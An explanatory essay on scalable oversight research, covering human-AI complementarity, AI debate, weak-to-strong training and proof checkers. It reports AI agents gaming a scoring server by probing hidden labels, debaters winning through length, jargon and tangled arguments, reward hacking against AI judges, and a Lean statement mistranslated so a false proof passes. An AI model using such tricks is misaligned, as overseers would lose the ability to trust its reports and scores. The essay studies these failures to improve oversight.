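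Extra votes from copies of one model add even less information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes by Qwen3 models on one benchmark. By the usual formula, *n* votes with error correlation ρ carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes, so five votes at ρ = 0.95 carry about as much as 1.04 independent votes.

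### Two kinds of help

Shi and colleagues tested two ways of helping the raters. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. Sonnet had ranked the answers, but the display shuffled them and hid its confidence so that raters wouldn't simply pick the top-ranked one.

In the other, Gemini divided the task into subtasks and answered each one several times, treating agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the rater could edit, and left the other subtasks to the rater. It then broke down whatever was still unresolved, or combined the answers into a final one for the rater to review.

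| Committee | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | about 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% | 78.0% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | about 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% | about 72% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | about 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% | 76.6% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | about 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% | about 71% |

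Overall accuracy barely changed, but on the items the AI got wrong, committees lost around 40% of their correct answers. With subtasks, the raters became slightly more accurate but less useful as a check, because the best result any selector could get from their answers fell by about five points. A developer who tracked only the raters' overall accuracy would have counted this as an improvement. The approximate figures are calculated from the published ones.

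The loss matters most where a missed error is dangerous. In one dataset, unaided committees missed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans. They missed 18.8% when given candidate answers and 15.1% when given subtasks, although they got better at recognising safe plans.

Hiding the ranking evidently did not stop raters from following the AI. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where the AI's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right. Among raters who chose a listed answer, only 11% chose the right one in a dataset about lying, and 16% in one about users' preferences. Picking at random from three candidates would have been right a third of the time, so the wrong answer or its rationale must have been more convincing than the right one.

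A simpler problem was that the subtasks left people little to do. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were again approving an AI's work.

The average obscures large differences between datasets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small dataset about bias and fairness, but accuracy fell by 26 points with candidate answers on a set of factual questions. Unlike the AI that Shi and colleagues used for comparison, neither assistant could search the web, which probably made their help on the factual questions less useful than it could have been.

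There are other reasons for caution. The raters were crowd workers paid $15 for a session of about an hour, not specialists in AI safety. Shi and colleagues ran the aided and unaided conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so some of the differences may come from who took part. Only 11 people supplied the unaided judgments of agents' plans. The researchers also picked datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, to leave people room to contribute. They rejected a test that involved finding hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%. The opportunity can never exceed the AI's error rate, so on that test it could have been at most 4.2%.

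### Choosing between the person and the AI

A developer can instead collect the raters' answers and the AI's separately and have software choose between them. Like the physician, the software must then tell good advice from bad. It is more accurate than the AI alone only if it switches to the human answer more often when the human is right and the AI is wrong than when the AI is right and the human is wrong.

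Shi and colleagues tried several rules for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's, such as taking the more confident answer, or using the person's answer when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers, and for each one counted only the rule that did best on the test items. The result still averaged 0.3 points below the better single source, while a perfect selector would have gained more than ten points.

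The confidence scores were too weak a guide to which answers were right. When one of a model's right answers was compared with one of its wrong ones, the right answer had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini. Agreement among the human raters was a poorer guide, at 64%, where chance would give 50%. Combining human and model confidence did not consistently help.

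### Evidence without a verdict

An earlier Google DeepMind experiment had more success with both methods. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini for factual accuracy. Rishub Jain also led the later project by Shi and colleagues, so the contrasting results don't come from rival groups.

A fact-checking AI with a search engine correctly judged 87.7% of a set of sentences, while the majority vote of unaided people was right on 80.6%. The AI checked each sentence 50 times and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

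Jain and colleagues then varied what these people could see. Some saw everything the AI had produced, including its reasoning and verdict. They did much better than unaided people when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong. Others saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences the AI had misjudged, their accuracy was 64.0% rather than 61.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. This was the only display that helped people when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong.

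When a rater sees a quotation from a web page, the rater still has to decide what it proves, and the quotation may be accurate even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. By contrast, Sonnet's rationales in the later experiment were arguments for particular answers. Shi and colleagues now see showing evidence without a verdict as a promising place to start, along with cognitive forcing.

With evidence and majority votes for the doubtful sentences, the combined system was 91.3% accurate. It showed complementarity, meaning that it was more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. It was about eleven percentage points more accurate than the unaided people in it, which contradicts the strong form of the claim for this arrangement.

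But nobody reviewed the sentences the AI was confident about. The AI made about 236 errors in all, and only about 111 of them were in the 280 sentences that people reviewed. The other 125 or so make up roughly three-quarters of the errors left in the final system, and no amount of help for the reviewers could have removed them. A model that was confidently and consistently wrong about something dangerous would escape review in the same way.

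Jain and colleagues also picked the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. When they later returned to the same pool of raters, individuals' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, apparently with practice. Showing evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence now lowered accuracy. A company would have to keep testing whether AI help still benefits its own reviewers as they improve.

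### Debate between two AIs

One of Jain's displays gave raters two full AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it wasn't. This display neither helped nor hurt the raters. It was a one-round version of debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their judges.

Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making statements. A person reads the exchange and decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

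Suppose two AIs disagree about whether a forty-page lease lets a tenant sublet the flat. One argues that it does. The other points to clause 14, which forbids subletting without written consent. The judge now only has to read clause 14 instead of the whole lease. If the first AI replies that clause 30 overrides it, the judge reads clause 30. Each reply narrows the dispute until the judge can check the point that remains.

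If the claim about lying holds, a debater who lies will lose to one who exposes the lie. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, both therefore tell the truth as convincingly as they can. After being trained through debate, the AI could answer questions directly, without people having to judge every answer.

Some questions are harder to narrow down. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the examples of which restaurant to visit and which of two immigration policies is better for society. On such questions, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

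Some direct evidence suggests that AI debaters argue better for the truth than for falsehoods. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that models were more persuasive when assigned the correct answer, and that this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models were more persuasive when defending positions that matched their prior beliefs. Both results may partly reflect how developers trained these models, since a model trained to be honest gets little practice at lying.

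### Experiments with human judges

Early tests of debate were disappointing. In 2022, one- and two-round debates between people did not significantly improve judges' answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used longer debates in which the debaters could quote from a story that the judge could not see. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate was effective with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4 as the debaters.

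The 2024 experiment on persuasive debaters had a much better result. Human judges were right 60% of the time without a debate and 88% with one, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion. The same project also tested consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong. With AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive raised the judge's accuracy, while making the consultant more persuasive lowered it. Wen and colleagues' trained models were in effect consultants, since no opponent argued against them.

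In these successes, the judges could not see the story, so part of the gain came from debaters quoting the relevant passages. A busy overseer might need that help, but these results don't show that debate helps a judge who has all the facts and can't work out what follows from them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Where the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, judges did not do significantly better with debate than when asked the question directly.

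In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to human judges and hid nothing from them. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges picked the statement they thought was true before and after reading the debate. Carro and colleagues chose the judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

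Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not really change with a single consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly helped, but the judges' final accuracy was still low. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges giving 38 correct verdicts before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 is too few to show that they did better than a coin toss.

Pooling the verdicts helped more. When groups voted after the debate, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges talk to each other after the debate added nothing. Confidence was also a useful sign of accuracy, unlike in Dissanayake's study of developers. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. A safety system could act on those verdicts and send the rest to somebody with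 more time.

AI judges did not benefit in the same way. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the answers already, so they had little to gain. Still, a developer can't assume that a debate format that helps people will also help a model that replaces them.

### Winning without being right

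*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a debater tries to manipulate the judge, which Carro's debaters were not instructed to do. The debates were about detective stories with known solutions. One AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side, sometimes the honest one, also used a rhetorical trick. It repeated an early framing to anchor the judge, argued at greater length, used professional jargon, or relied on logical fallacies.

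The tricks moved the verdicts of 369 judges by 8.6 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards whichever side used them. Greater length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the study was too small to confirm an effect for any single trick. Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had argued manipulatively. Of those who could, 48% voted for that side, compared with 63% of everyone else.

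The order of speaking affected the judges' accuracy, which was 63% when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The average over both orders was about 52%, so the debates as a whole gave these judges almost no help in telling the culprit from the innocent suspect. The stories may have been unusually hard, since Liu and colleagues paired the culprit with the innocent suspect readers had found most suspicious.

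They also kept only the tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and told the debaters to use them. Debaters might not pick up such tricks by themselves, but training rewards whatever wins. An 8.6-point edge is close to the 60–40 preference in the earlier flattery example, which training could turn into a strong habit. If both sides learned the tricks, the effects might cancel out, but the judge would have to find the truth despite rhetoric from both sides.

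Judges might be more accurate if a form made them name the evidence for each side before they vote. Among participants who explained their verdict, those who mentioned physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Careful readers may just be more likely to mention evidence, but the form would be easy to test, and human courts have tried similar checklists.

### Training against a judge

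Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained theirs. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting faults in the judge, as Wen and colleagues' models did with human judges. Here the judge was an AI, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the researchers trained a stronger model from the same family. The tasks were mathematics problems, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results, not to train the model.

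When the judge saw only the model's solution, the model's scores kept rising while its solutions got worse. With debate, where the judge also saw a critique written by the same model in the role of an opponent, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The difference at the peak is small, but accuracy then held up with debate, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

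This is the best evidence so far that an opponent can prevent the damage Wen and colleagues found, but Kenton and colleagues got this result only after limiting critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate because the judge was swayed by length. The limit also kept the critic from explaining difficult points properly. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Going by Liu's estimate, people may also be swayed by length, and they have other weaknesses that a word limit wouldn't fix.

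A critic also has to know something that the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker AI judges on programming and logic puzzles. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked much less once a critic had spoken, and summarised the objection as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few for a firm rule, but the drop in checking resembles that of Shi's raters, who did less of their own checking when the AI had filled in the answers.

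Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique brought nearly all of the benefit, and that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. If the same is true for human judges, they would have much less to read.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

The lease was an easy case because the honest debater could point to the clause that settled the matter. A dishonest debater may be able to make an argument whose false step nobody can find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

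*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example from number theory. Suppose one AI claims that a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows the other AI that the number is not prime, so at least one of the thousand claims must be false. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors of a large number, so the second AI can't tell which. If only one claim is false and the second AI challenges one at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. The dishonest AI therefore almost always wins, because the debate settles on a claim that is true.

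The judge could also run the quick test in this case, but there may be no such test for a long argument about whether a new drug or AI model is safe. The first debater does not have to know where the false step is either. It only needs a long enough argument with a wrong conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game, in which the second AI gives a probability for each claim instead of having to name the false one. The first AI must then show that one of these estimates is wrong. With a thousand claims and one unknown error, the second AI can put each claim at 99.9%, and the first AI can't fault any of those estimates unless it knows where the error is. Yet if the estimates are independent, the probability that all thousand claims are true is only 37%, so the tangled argument is no longer persuasive. The AI that made the argument now has to find its weak step. This result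 is theoretical, and the judge still has to settle whatever small dispute remains at the end.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that debate therefore helps only if the judge has a minimum level of ability. The judge must decide the final point correctly, based on the evidence rather than on how fluently or how long a debater speaks. As with AI judges in training, systematic errors do more damage than random ones. If a judge always gets one out of twenty kinds of small question wrong, a dishonest debater who can steer every dispute to that kind will win every time.

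Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the danger. In their own experiment, debaters argued for statements assigned in advance, so nobody was searching for the judges' blind spots. Voting raised accuracy there, but it protects against a debate steered toward blind spots only if the jurors have different ones. Jurors drawn from one profession or one crowd-work website may share quite a few.

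## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Debate and the other aids in the last section are meant to improve the judge's verdicts. A developer could instead train a capable model on flawed verdicts and hope that it becomes more reliable than the people who gave them. If it did, that would refute the strong form of the claim in a case that should favour it, because the model's only feedback is the flawed verdicts.

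Researchers call this effect weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model as the supervisor in place of a human. They first trained this supervisor on correct labels for a task, but it still often made mistakes. It then labelled new examples, and they trained a much larger model, the student, only on those labels, including the wrong ones.

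In practice, the student might serve as a reward model or as a classifier that screens an agent's commands. People would label the training examples, and the student would make every judgment after that. Any error it had learned would persist unless another check caught it.

### How much of the gap the student recovers

Burns and colleagues compare the student with a ceiling, which is the same large model trained on correct labels. The performance gap recovered is

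(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 20 percentage points, a score of 0.75. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 0, and one that did as well as it would have with correct labels would score 1.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
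|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks (ethics, common sense, sentiment and others) | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
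| ChatGPT preference data (which answer did a person prefer?) | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Training the student on the text of the answers first, without the ratings: 0.1 to 0.2 more |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, so the strong form of the claim is false as a general rule about training. But they scored lowest on the preference data, the task closest to what human raters do for commercial models. The "correct" labels for that task were human votes, so even a score of 1 would only mean that a student predicted those votes as well as a model trained on them directly.

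### Why a student can beat its supervisor

Training can cancel a supervisor's random errors, much as averaging many raters does. If a supervisor labels 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and errs at random, a student that learns the most common label for each type of question will get them all right. If the supervisor always mislabels the same 40% of question types, the student predicts its labels best by repeating those errors, so it also gets 60% right.

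Cancelling random errors can't be the whole explanation, because a small model's errors aren't random. The student also learned a good deal in pre-training, and may already represent the difference between a true and a false answer to a science question. If so, rough labels only have to indicate which distinction the developers want.

Burns and colleagues tested whether the pattern of errors matters by making sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they built the supervisor from a subset of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce its errors, the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's opinion to every question, written as "I think this is correct. What do you think?"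 The average gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, because the student could predict every label by agreeing with the prompt.

Even without such a hint, students learned some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the gap recovered on the language benchmarks by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that developers should avoid training the strong model for too long.

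The confidence method in the table works against this copying. For each example, the student trains towards a mixture of two answers,

(1 − *α*) × (supervisor's label) + *α* × (student's own current answer),

where true counts as 1 and false as 0. The weight *α* rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor's label is "true" and the student leans towards "false", the target is 0.25, so training pushes the student further towards its own view.

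This training method is odd for a safety measure because it teaches a model to overrule its overseer. Burns and colleagues assume that the pre-trained model has no long-term goals that would lead it to deceive anyone. Control-based safety doesn't assume this, so a developer who doubts the model's aims can't rely on this method alone.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly what a student inherits in a simple mathematical setting. They split the supervisor's squared error into a part that the student is able to represent, which it copies, and a part that it can't represent, which it filters out. The student's error is then

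(its error with perfect labels) + (the copied part).

The student beats its supervisor only if the part of the supervisor's error that it filters out is larger than the error the student would make with perfect labels. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on which part of the supervisor's error is large. A developer who picks the most accurate supervisor may therefore get a worse student than a less accurate supervisor would have produced.

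Supervisors can also teach a student things it doesn't know. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, students 82.5% and ceiling models 86.3%, so the students recovered a little under half of the gap. The student was right 71.9% of the time when the ceiling model was right and the supervisor wrong, and 42.2% of the time when the reverse was true. Some of that 42.2% may be luck on close calls, but a student that was right whenever either the supervisor or the ceiling model was right would have reached 89.2%, which is 2.9 points above the supposed ceiling.

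Goel and colleagues found that student models gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors made different mistakes, even after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. This is encouraging for human supervisors, because in Shi and colleagues' complementarity experiments, people's errors overlapped less with a model's than two models' errors did with each other.

### Errors that people make

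A strong model may copy human errors more readily than a small model's. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but those supervisors were small models, and pre-training gives a student much less practice at predicting a smaller model's mistakes than at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. A future model might therefore learn what a person would say more easily than what is true, and what a person would say would also fit the human labels better.

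Some human errors also follow a simple pattern, such as a rater's preference for long or confident answers. When Burns and colleagues put all the wrong labels on the longest examples, student models learned those errors much faster than they learned the errors of a small model.

For another reason, the benchmarks probably overstate how well the method works. Much of the right information was in the students' training text because people had written it. A student's knowledge may be harder to draw out on a question that no person has ever answered correctly.

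In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) provide a rare comparison with real human labels. They chose a task at which models far surpass people: identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on the test examples. A model prompted with human-labelled examples fell well short of its full ability, while one trained without human labels reached 80%, the same as with correct labels.

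Their method starts with a few random labels and adds or revises one at a time, favouring sets in which the model can predict each label from all the others. A separate rule removes contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being marked correct. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used a version of this method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. When another of Anthropic's reward models scored the assistants, this one matched, on average, one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

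The blog experiment is a weak test of whether student models can overcome human errors. It supplied only 48 human-labelled examples, and 53.8% of the labels were correct, so a student model could learn almost nothing from them. It does show that training on human labels can make a model perform worse than it already can. But the label-free method can find only distinctions that the model already makes. For example, the method did no better than guessing when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. People still have to supply any preference that the model could not have inferred without them.

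### Keeping only the labels worth learning

A developer can try to remove only the supervisor's bad labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, whether each label is correct. The student learns only from the labels with the highest scores. On general-knowledge questions, about 98% of the selected labels were correct, although the supervisor was right only about half the time.

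Another of their pairs shows a weakness in the performance gap recovered. The supervisor averaged 43.1% accuracy, and the student, a model with 13 billion parameters, was already far better before any training. The table gives the score calculated first from the supervisor's accuracy, as Burns and colleagues do, and then from the untrained student's.

| Student's training | Accuracy | Gap recovered, from the supervisor | Gain recovered, from the untrained student |
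|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Unfiltered labels | 74.7% | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Filtered labels | 80.9% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 1 | 1 |

The student recovers four-fifths of the gap by the first measure without learning anything from its supervisor. A high score can therefore mean that a student could already do the task. Readers can learn little about the labels from the score unless the researchers also report how the student performed before it was trained on them.

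The filter does well by either measure, but it needs correct labels from a related source. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on one set of multiple-choice questions and used it on others. It became less reliable when they moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple choice to chess. To use it on human supervisors' labels, somebody would have to collect questions that experts can answer but ordinary raters often can't. The filter also couldn't read a human rater's internal activity, so it would have to rely on other signs of a bad label.

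### AI agents try to raise the score

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes how the agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings in a common forum. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat answers was better.

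Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents, who could invent methods while the researchers tuned existing ones, but that advantage does not easily explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

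One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, searches inside the student, without using any labels, for a direction that separates pairs of opposite statements. The supervisor's labels then help determine which end of that direction means "better" and which examples should get more weight. Even a supervisor only somewhat better than chance can identify the "better" end, unless its errors are biased toward the other end.

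The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' sandboxes, but a server would score any set of predictions as often as the agents asked.

- On mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most frequent answer was often the right one, so they needed neither the supervisor nor the student.
- On coding problems, they worked out which model had written each solution and how often that model was right. They also wrote tests and ran the code.
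- They trained with many random starting points, kept the version that happened to score best, and used it to train the next.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The 0.97 partly reflects picking the best of many attempts on the same test, so results on new tasks are more informative. The best method carried over to both mathematics and coding, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers also took a method that had scored 0.78 and applied it to a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect the gain was small because they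 drew too weak a signal from the larger model, not because the idea can't work.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classes the project as work on an automatically scored task. The agents in that study made little progress on research questions without such a score. In the project, every score came from comparing predictions with correct labels. The methods themselves may not need correct labels, but the project's agents could recognise a good method only because somebody had those labels.

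### When nobody has the correct answers

Without correct labels, a developer can't train a ceiling model, and so can't calculate the gap recovered. They could still test whether the student is more accurate than its supervisor. On yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the student is more accurate if it is right in more than half of the disagreements. If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the student 75%, they might disagree on 25% of questions, with the student right on 20% and the supervisor on 5%. If an expert checked 20 randomly chosen disagreements and sided with the student on 15, that would be good evidence that the student is more accurate, since two equally accurate models would produce a result at least that favorable to the student only about 2% of the time.

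Somebody has to be able to label some answers correctly, though this takes very little work. Li and Cai prove that, in their setting, no amount of unlabelled data can replace these correct labels. They construct two situations in which the questions, the supervisors' labels and the students' answers are identical, but the true answers differ. Training on the first supervisor's labels helps in one situation and does harm in the other. In their simulations, between about 100 and 750 correct labels were enough to decide reliably whether to train on a supervisor's labels, depending on how many separate decisions there were.

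*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a student whose answers are confident and consistent has found the truth. Canavan and colleagues tested several methods that use no labels for the task, including one of the type that the agents' 0.93 method starts from. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced answers that tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem cut most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. The study did not test weak-to-strong training, where even poor labels might steer the student away from such mistakes, though labels with the same political leaning would confirm the error. Canavan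 and colleagues could detect these failures only because they had the right answers, and they warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that developers have to predict how training will carry over to tasks that nobody can check. The obvious approach is to train on questions that people can answer and hope that the skill extends to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried this by training student models on easy chess puzzles with correct labels. The students improved on puzzles well beyond the difficulty they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. A developer who could check answers only up to 1,500 would have seen steady improvement and no sign that it stopped on harder puzzles.

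## Proof checkers and automatic tests as judges

In some fields, a developer can use a program to check answers of any difficulty, so nobody has to follow the work. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. A dishonest debater could beat a human judge by hiding one false claim among a thousand, but a proof checker checks every claim and rejects the argument if any of them doesn't follow.

### How a proof checker works

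Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel decides whether a proof is valid, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as a program with "the minimum amount of machinery required" to do so. Every step must follow by a fixed rule from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. If one line proves that a number is even, and another proves that the square of every even number is even, the kernel will accept a third stating that this number's square is even. It won't accept a line because it sounds plausible or a famous mathematician wrote it.

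The rest of Lean, including the tools that search for proofs and fill in routine steps, doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The AI that writes the proof doesn't have to be reliable either, which is why proof checking suits control-based safety. An author can write "sorry" to make Lean accept a step without proof, but according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, one command lists every unproved assumption behind a theorem.

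On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are many-dimensional relatives of the cube. It said that the number of edges you must walk along to get from one corner to another is at most a polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces. Kalai (2026) recounts in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that mathematicians had tried to settle the question in an open online project in 2010. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepted the disproof without having looked at it, because it came with a Lean certificate, a version of the proof that Lean's kernel can check. Nobody could check the counterexample by inspecting it, since the smallest one has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI's estimate that Huiberts quotes.

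Other certificates are too long to read. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 604 days.

People have managed to follow some of these proofs. In early November a startup announced an AI's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture, but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone over it. Four of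 those experts wrote up the proof for other researchers in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026).

Human understanding is useful here even if the certificate settles that the theorem is true, because a proof checker can't stop people from drawing the wrong conclusion from it. After the announcement, one computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson points out that the theorem rules out only one type of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist.

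### Whether the statement is the right one

The kernel's verdict applies to the statement as written in Lean, so somebody still has to judge whether that statement matches the claim people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

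In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. The author forgot to require positive numbers. The mistake does little damage here, because a false statement has no valid proof and anyone who tries to prove it will get stuck.

A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made one. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. Someone could mistranslate this into Lean by asking for primes *p* and *q* with *p* + *q* − *n* = 0. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the equation for every *n* from 6 up. Karazoupis's version relied on this kind of truncation, and all six kernel checks accepted the proof.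 He then used exact arithmetic to test the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers, and it was a real solution only for 6.

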